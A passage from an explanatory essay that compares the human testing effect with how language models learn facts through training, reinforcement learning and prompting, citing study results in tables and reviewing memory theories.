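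Other copies of the models were trained on the texts alone, on the texts and then, in a separate stage, on all the questions and answers, or on texts with ordinary comprehension questions. The table gives the four models' average score on three tests in each field.

| Further training | Finance | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.3 | 37.3 |
| Texts only | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Texts, then open questions in a separate stage | 31.8 | 34.4 |
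| Texts mixed with comprehension questions | 33.8 | 34.8 |
| Texts mixed with open questions (TELLME) | 35.5 | 37.4 |

The equal-token comparison is between mixing the open questions with the texts and saving them for a separate stage. Mixing scored 3.3 points higher, averaged over both fields. Both versions contained the same texts and questions, so the difference reflects the order of the material, not whether quizzes beat rereading. Training on the texts alone is more like reading, but it used fewer tokens, and the models went through each text only once.

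The gains also look smaller when compared with the original models' scores. The paper's largest figure, a 23.6% improvement in finance, compares the 8-billion-parameter model's 38.8 with the 31.4 it scored when the questions came in a separate stage. That 31.4 was below the model's original score of 33.1, while training on the texts alone had raised it to 37.4. In medicine, the same model's score fell from 44.0 before further training to 42.6 with TELLME.

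Part of the gain in finance may come from learning how to answer questions. Before the extra training, all three Llama models scored 22.04 on a test of classifying statements about American monetary policy, as though each gave the same answer every time. With TELLME they scored between 26 and 31. On the finance questions from MMLU, which test stored knowledge more directly, the four models gained between 0.1 and 0.8 points.

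To test long-term memory, Kim and colleagues trained one copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 on finance texts alone and another on finance texts with questions. They then trained both copies on medical texts, going through the texts three times. The text-only copy lost 5.7% of its finance score and the quizzed copy lost 0.9%, which left the quizzed copy about three points ahead. This resembles the slower forgetting of students who practise recall. However, perplexity on finance articles, a measure of prediction error, rose by almost the same amount in both copies, 2.65% for the text-only copy and 2.5% for the quizzed one. The quizzes may therefore have protected the habit of answering questions more than the knowledge of finance. The result also comes from a single small model.

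GPT-4o-mini supplied every answer in this experiment, and training adjusted the models' weights to make those answers more probable, so the models never practised recall themselves. A student doing the same would be reading a worksheet with the answers already filled in. The finance answers also had little to do with the article, since only 15% of their content words appeared in it, compared with 87% for the comprehension questions.

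In a variant, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote its own questions and answers. This is closer to recall, because the model had to draw on its own knowledge to go beyond the text. It scored 33.6 in finance, compared with 33.9 using GPT-4o-mini's material and a starting score of 33.0. It received no feedback on whether its answers were right.

Another result casts doubt on the value of the open questions. TELLME trains a model to predict the texts and answers but not the questions, while the method with comprehension questions originally trained it to predict all three. When Kim and colleagues left the comprehension questions out of what the model had to predict, the 3-billion model's finance score rose to 34.8 and the 8-billion model's to 40.2, both higher than with TELLME. The comprehension material contained nearly twice as many questions and answers as TELLME's, so the amount of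 practice may matter more than the kind.

Tests and reading are also hard to compare in training. A model learns from plain text by assigning a probability to each next token, and training then corrects it. In this sense, every word of an article is a small test with feedback for the model, whereas a student can read without trying to guess what comes next.

### A training study with a rereading arm

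*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) did include a group that only reread. One version of Llama 3.1 8B trained repeatedly on Wikipedia articles containing the answers to 3,449 SimpleQA questions. Others trained on about four billion words of new text based on those articles: paraphrases, questions and answers, or a mixture called Active Reading. For this mixture, a model first proposed ways to study each article, such as making a timeline or linking a fact to related ones, and then wrote the material. Each version trained for 20,000 steps. The researchers repeated the experiment with company filings and questions that mostly ask for information stated in them.

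| Training material | Wikipedia questions correct (%) | Finance questions correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, written with the type of test in mind | 66.3 | 61.5 |

Rereading did worst by a wide margin, as it does for students after a week. But the question format can't be the main reason, because in finance paraphrases did as well as questions and answers, and Active Reading beat both on both tests. Lin and colleagues found that the questions and answers covered slightly more of the test answers than Active Reading did, so coverage doesn't explain Active Reading's lead. The methods that produced the most varied texts generally worked best. Variety therefore seems to explain the ranking better than testing does.

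The model that wrote the study material had the source document in its context, like a student making flashcards from an open textbook, so none of this was recall either.

### Rewarding a model's own recall

Reinforcement learning is closer to recall practice, because the model has to produce an answer before it gets feedback. After testing the "think step-by-step" cue, Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, without any documents. The model made eight attempts at each question, each with its own reasoning trace. An exact answer earned a reward of 1, a longer answer that contained the right one earned 0.5, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Ignoring the required format incurred a small penalty.

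Each attempt then received a score relative to the other attempts at the same question:

Aₖ = rₖ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8,

where rₖ is the reward for attempt k. If two of the eight answers are exactly right and the rest are wrong, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts score 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the whole text of the right attempts more probable, including their reasoning, and the text of the wrong ones less so.

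| Test | Before training | After imitating its own correct traces | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

The gain was 9.9 points on TriviaQA but between 0.6 and 4.2 points on the other tests. The smallest gain, on SimpleQA, was not statistically significant.

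This resembles testing with feedback, but the feedback is less informative than what most students get, because the reward reflects whether an answer was right without supplying the right answer. If all eight attempts are wrong and earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Students who practise without feedback have a similar problem with the ideas they fail to recall.

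The experiment also measured something different from the classic experiments on the testing effect, in which students took a final test on the passage they had practised. Ma and Hewitt scored the model on questions it had not trained on, so its gains probably come more from a better way of answering trivia questions than from stronger memories of the practised facts. Its score on the MATH problems also rose, from 80.9% to 83.9%, although it had trained only on trivia.

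When the trained model succeeded where the original had failed, it often just gave the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model answered "Rudyard Kipling" at once. Reasoning traces became slightly longer on average after training, but they don't show the model searching its memory more thoroughly.

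The version closest to a rereading group in this study was trained to imitate correct traces that the original model had produced before training began. It in effect reread the model's past successes, while the version trained with reinforcement learning generated new answers each time. The reinforcement learning version did better on every test, but it also learned from failures and used about 317,000 attempts, compared with roughly 190,000 traces for the imitating version.

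Other recent work also favours training on fresh attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model trained on its own current attempts at programming problems did better than one trained to imitate a fixed set of successful solutions, and it lost less of its other abilities. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a model learned new facts well with a related method but poorly with continued training on plain text. The paper's explanation, which has little to do with memory, is that a model that only imitates good examples is never trained on the situations its own mistakes create, so one error can lead to more.

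No published study seems to have trained one copy of a model by recall and another by rereading the same source for the same number of tokens. Lin and colleagues included rereading but not recall. Ma and Hewitt did include recall, but there was no source for the model to reread. A proper counterpart to the 2006 experiments would need both conditions, followed by training on something else before the final test.

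### Comparing students with prompts

That last step matters because a student forgets over a week, while a model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it further. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) showed a six-billion-parameter model several hundred new sentences, three times each, and then trained it on news articles. The model's ability to complete the sentences from their first halves dropped steeply over about the first ten updates and then declined slowly, with some remaining after 100,000 updates.

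How well a model retains a fact may also depend less on how it learned that fact than on how it learns later ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned one fact and then ten others, with either repeated statements or varied examples used at each stage. When the ten later facts came from varied examples, the model retained the first fact 44% to 48% of the time, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When they came from repeated statements, retention was 37.6 percentage points lower on average. The testing effect, by contrast, depends on how people practise the original material.

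Students who reread do better on a test five minutes later, while those who practice recall do better after a week. A model doesn't forget its prompt in this way, so prompting has no equivalent of that reversal. If anything, a prompt is like the five-minute test, except that the model can still consult the material.

People and models also reread different things. The students reread the passage that contained the answers, while a rereading prompt usually repeats only the question. Students wouldn't be expected to learn history by rereading an exam question. To imitate restudy, a prompt would have to include the source, and rereading would then easily outperform recall. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 7.4% of Lin and colleagues' Wikipedia questions from memory and 65.9% with the right documents in the prompt. The students who reread didn't have this advantage, because the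 experimenters took the passage away before the final test.

Effort is another difference. Karpicke explains that people gain more from recall when it is difficult but successful, which is why Bjork and Bjork call it a "desirable difficulty". A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether a question is easy or hard, so it can only put more computation into a hard question by writing more. GPT-OSS-20B wrote far more before its wrong answers to trivia questions than before its right ones, but the extra writing did not change its weights.

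Reinforcement learning has something like a desirable difficulty. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the average. With s successes, the positive scores add up to s(1 − s/8), which is zero if the model always fails or always succeeds and reaches its maximum of 2 when it succeeds half the time. The model therefore learns most from questions that are difficult but that it can sometimes answer, much as students seem to. For the model, this happens because engineers chose to subtract the average reward.

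Mistakes during recall also affect people and models differently. A wrong guess can help people remember the right answer, as with "tide – beach", but only if they then see the correction. A recall prompt provides no correction, so a false fact stays in the text and the model uses it when it answers. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found after traces with false facts.

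Training can reinforce a model's mistakes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined false facts that models had produced during the later stages of their training. As training continued, the models became more likely to choose them in multiple-choice tests, and the paper's memorisation score rose by an average of 4.83 points. Rewarding correct answers counteracts this by making wrong attempts less probable, but training a model on its own unchecked answers does not.

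Finally, rereading helps models for a reason that doesn't apply to students. Causal attention makes a model process the first words of a question without access to the later ones, and a second copy makes up for this. A student who reaches the end of a question can think again about its first words without rereading them. So the weak results of rereading in people are no reason to expect the same from rereading prompts.

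The same limit may explain a result from Kim and colleagues that goes against the human findings. People often benefit from trying to answer questions before they read a text. But when Kim and colleagues put the questions and answers before the articles, the average finance score was 32.7, the same as with no questions. Putting them after the articles raised it to 35.5. A model that reads the answers first can't connect them to an article it hasn't reached yet. The model also made no guesses of its own, and guessing seems to be what helps people.

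### The four theories applied to models

Psychologists' four explanations of the testing effect all concern how recall affects memory, so none can fully apply to a prompt, though some parts do.

*Transfer-appropriate processing*, the idea that practice should resemble the final test, applies better to training than to prompting, since a prompt has no practice session separate from the test. The evidence from training is mixed. Training on questions and answers beat training on paraphrases by 22 points on Wikipedia questions, as the theory would predict, but by almost nothing in finance. Preparing the Active Reading material to suit the type of test raised one score by three points and lowered the other by nearly five.

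The theory of *strength and retrieval effort* distinguishes storage strength from retrieval strength, much as Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding from recall. A prompt can make a stored fact easier to produce. But the theory's central claim is that successful recall strengthens the stored memory itself, and a prompt cannot do that.

A recall prompt looks most like *elaborative retrieval*, in which related ideas come to mind during the search for an answer. But in the theory, people store these ideas for later, whereas a model uses its related facts immediately and then loses them. Karpicke objects that many related words coming to mind at once should make the right one harder to find. Gekhman and colleagues compared related facts with filler in models and found that the facts help on average. The theory may therefore describe what happens in a prompt better than what happens in human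 memory.

Karpicke's preferred theory, the *episodic context* account, partly fits models. People search for a fact by trying to return to the circumstances in which they learned it, and models complete a fact best when given the passage in which they probably first encountered it. But the theory also assumes that successful recall adds the present circumstances to the stored memory, and a prompt does not change what a model has stored. Training might do so, since Lin and colleagues found that training on a fact in many different texts helped much more than training on it repeatedly in the same text.

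### What people and models have in common

Calderon and colleagues compare a fact that a language model has stored but can't produce to a word on the tip of someone's tongue. People often find the word by thinking of related things or of the place where they learned it, and models often recover such facts when they can write before answering. The researchers also point to the *feeling of knowing*, in which people who can't recall an answer expect to recognise it. Similarly, the models they studied often recognised the answers to reverse questions when they couldn't produce them.

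Orhan found a similar difference over time. As the model trained on news articles, it could tell the original sentences from new ones for much longer than it could complete them. Its recall declined steeply at first and then gradually, which resembles how people forget the Spanish they learned at school.

These comparisons leave out the feeling that gives both human states their names. Someone with a word on the tip of the tongue is confident of knowing it. Calderon and colleagues measured whether models could produce or recognise answers, but not whether the models could tell in advance which answers they would recognise after failing to produce them. They suggest that a gap between storing and recalling may arise in any system that stores information under one set of conditions and recalls it under another, but they do not claim that models have human-like cognitive processes.

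Gekhman and colleagues propose a more specific parallel, suggesting that the facts a model writes down prime the answer in a way similar to *spreading activation* in human memory. The psychologists Collins and Loftus described this process in 1975. In their theory, memory is a network of linked concepts, and thinking of one concept sends activation along its links, which makes neighbouring concepts easier to retrieve. Ma and Hewitt were "loosely inspired" by the same theory. Their training raised the model's scores, but the traces showed little sign of one idea leading to another, and Ma and Hewitt describe getting models to search their knowledge in this way as an open problem.

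The finding that related facts help more than filler fits spreading activation, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as a memorised sequence. Suppose a model has read many lists of the kings of Nepal. Once the first nine names are in its context, the tenth, Birendra, is the most probable continuation. Spreading activation would predict the same answer. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could shuffle the nine kings or replace them with facts about Birendra's family and reign that never appear in such lists. If the related facts helped as much as the ordered list, that would be evidence for a network of associations rather than a memorised sequence. Even then, it would show only that the model's knowledge is organised by association, as people's seems to be, and not that recalling a fact strengthens it.
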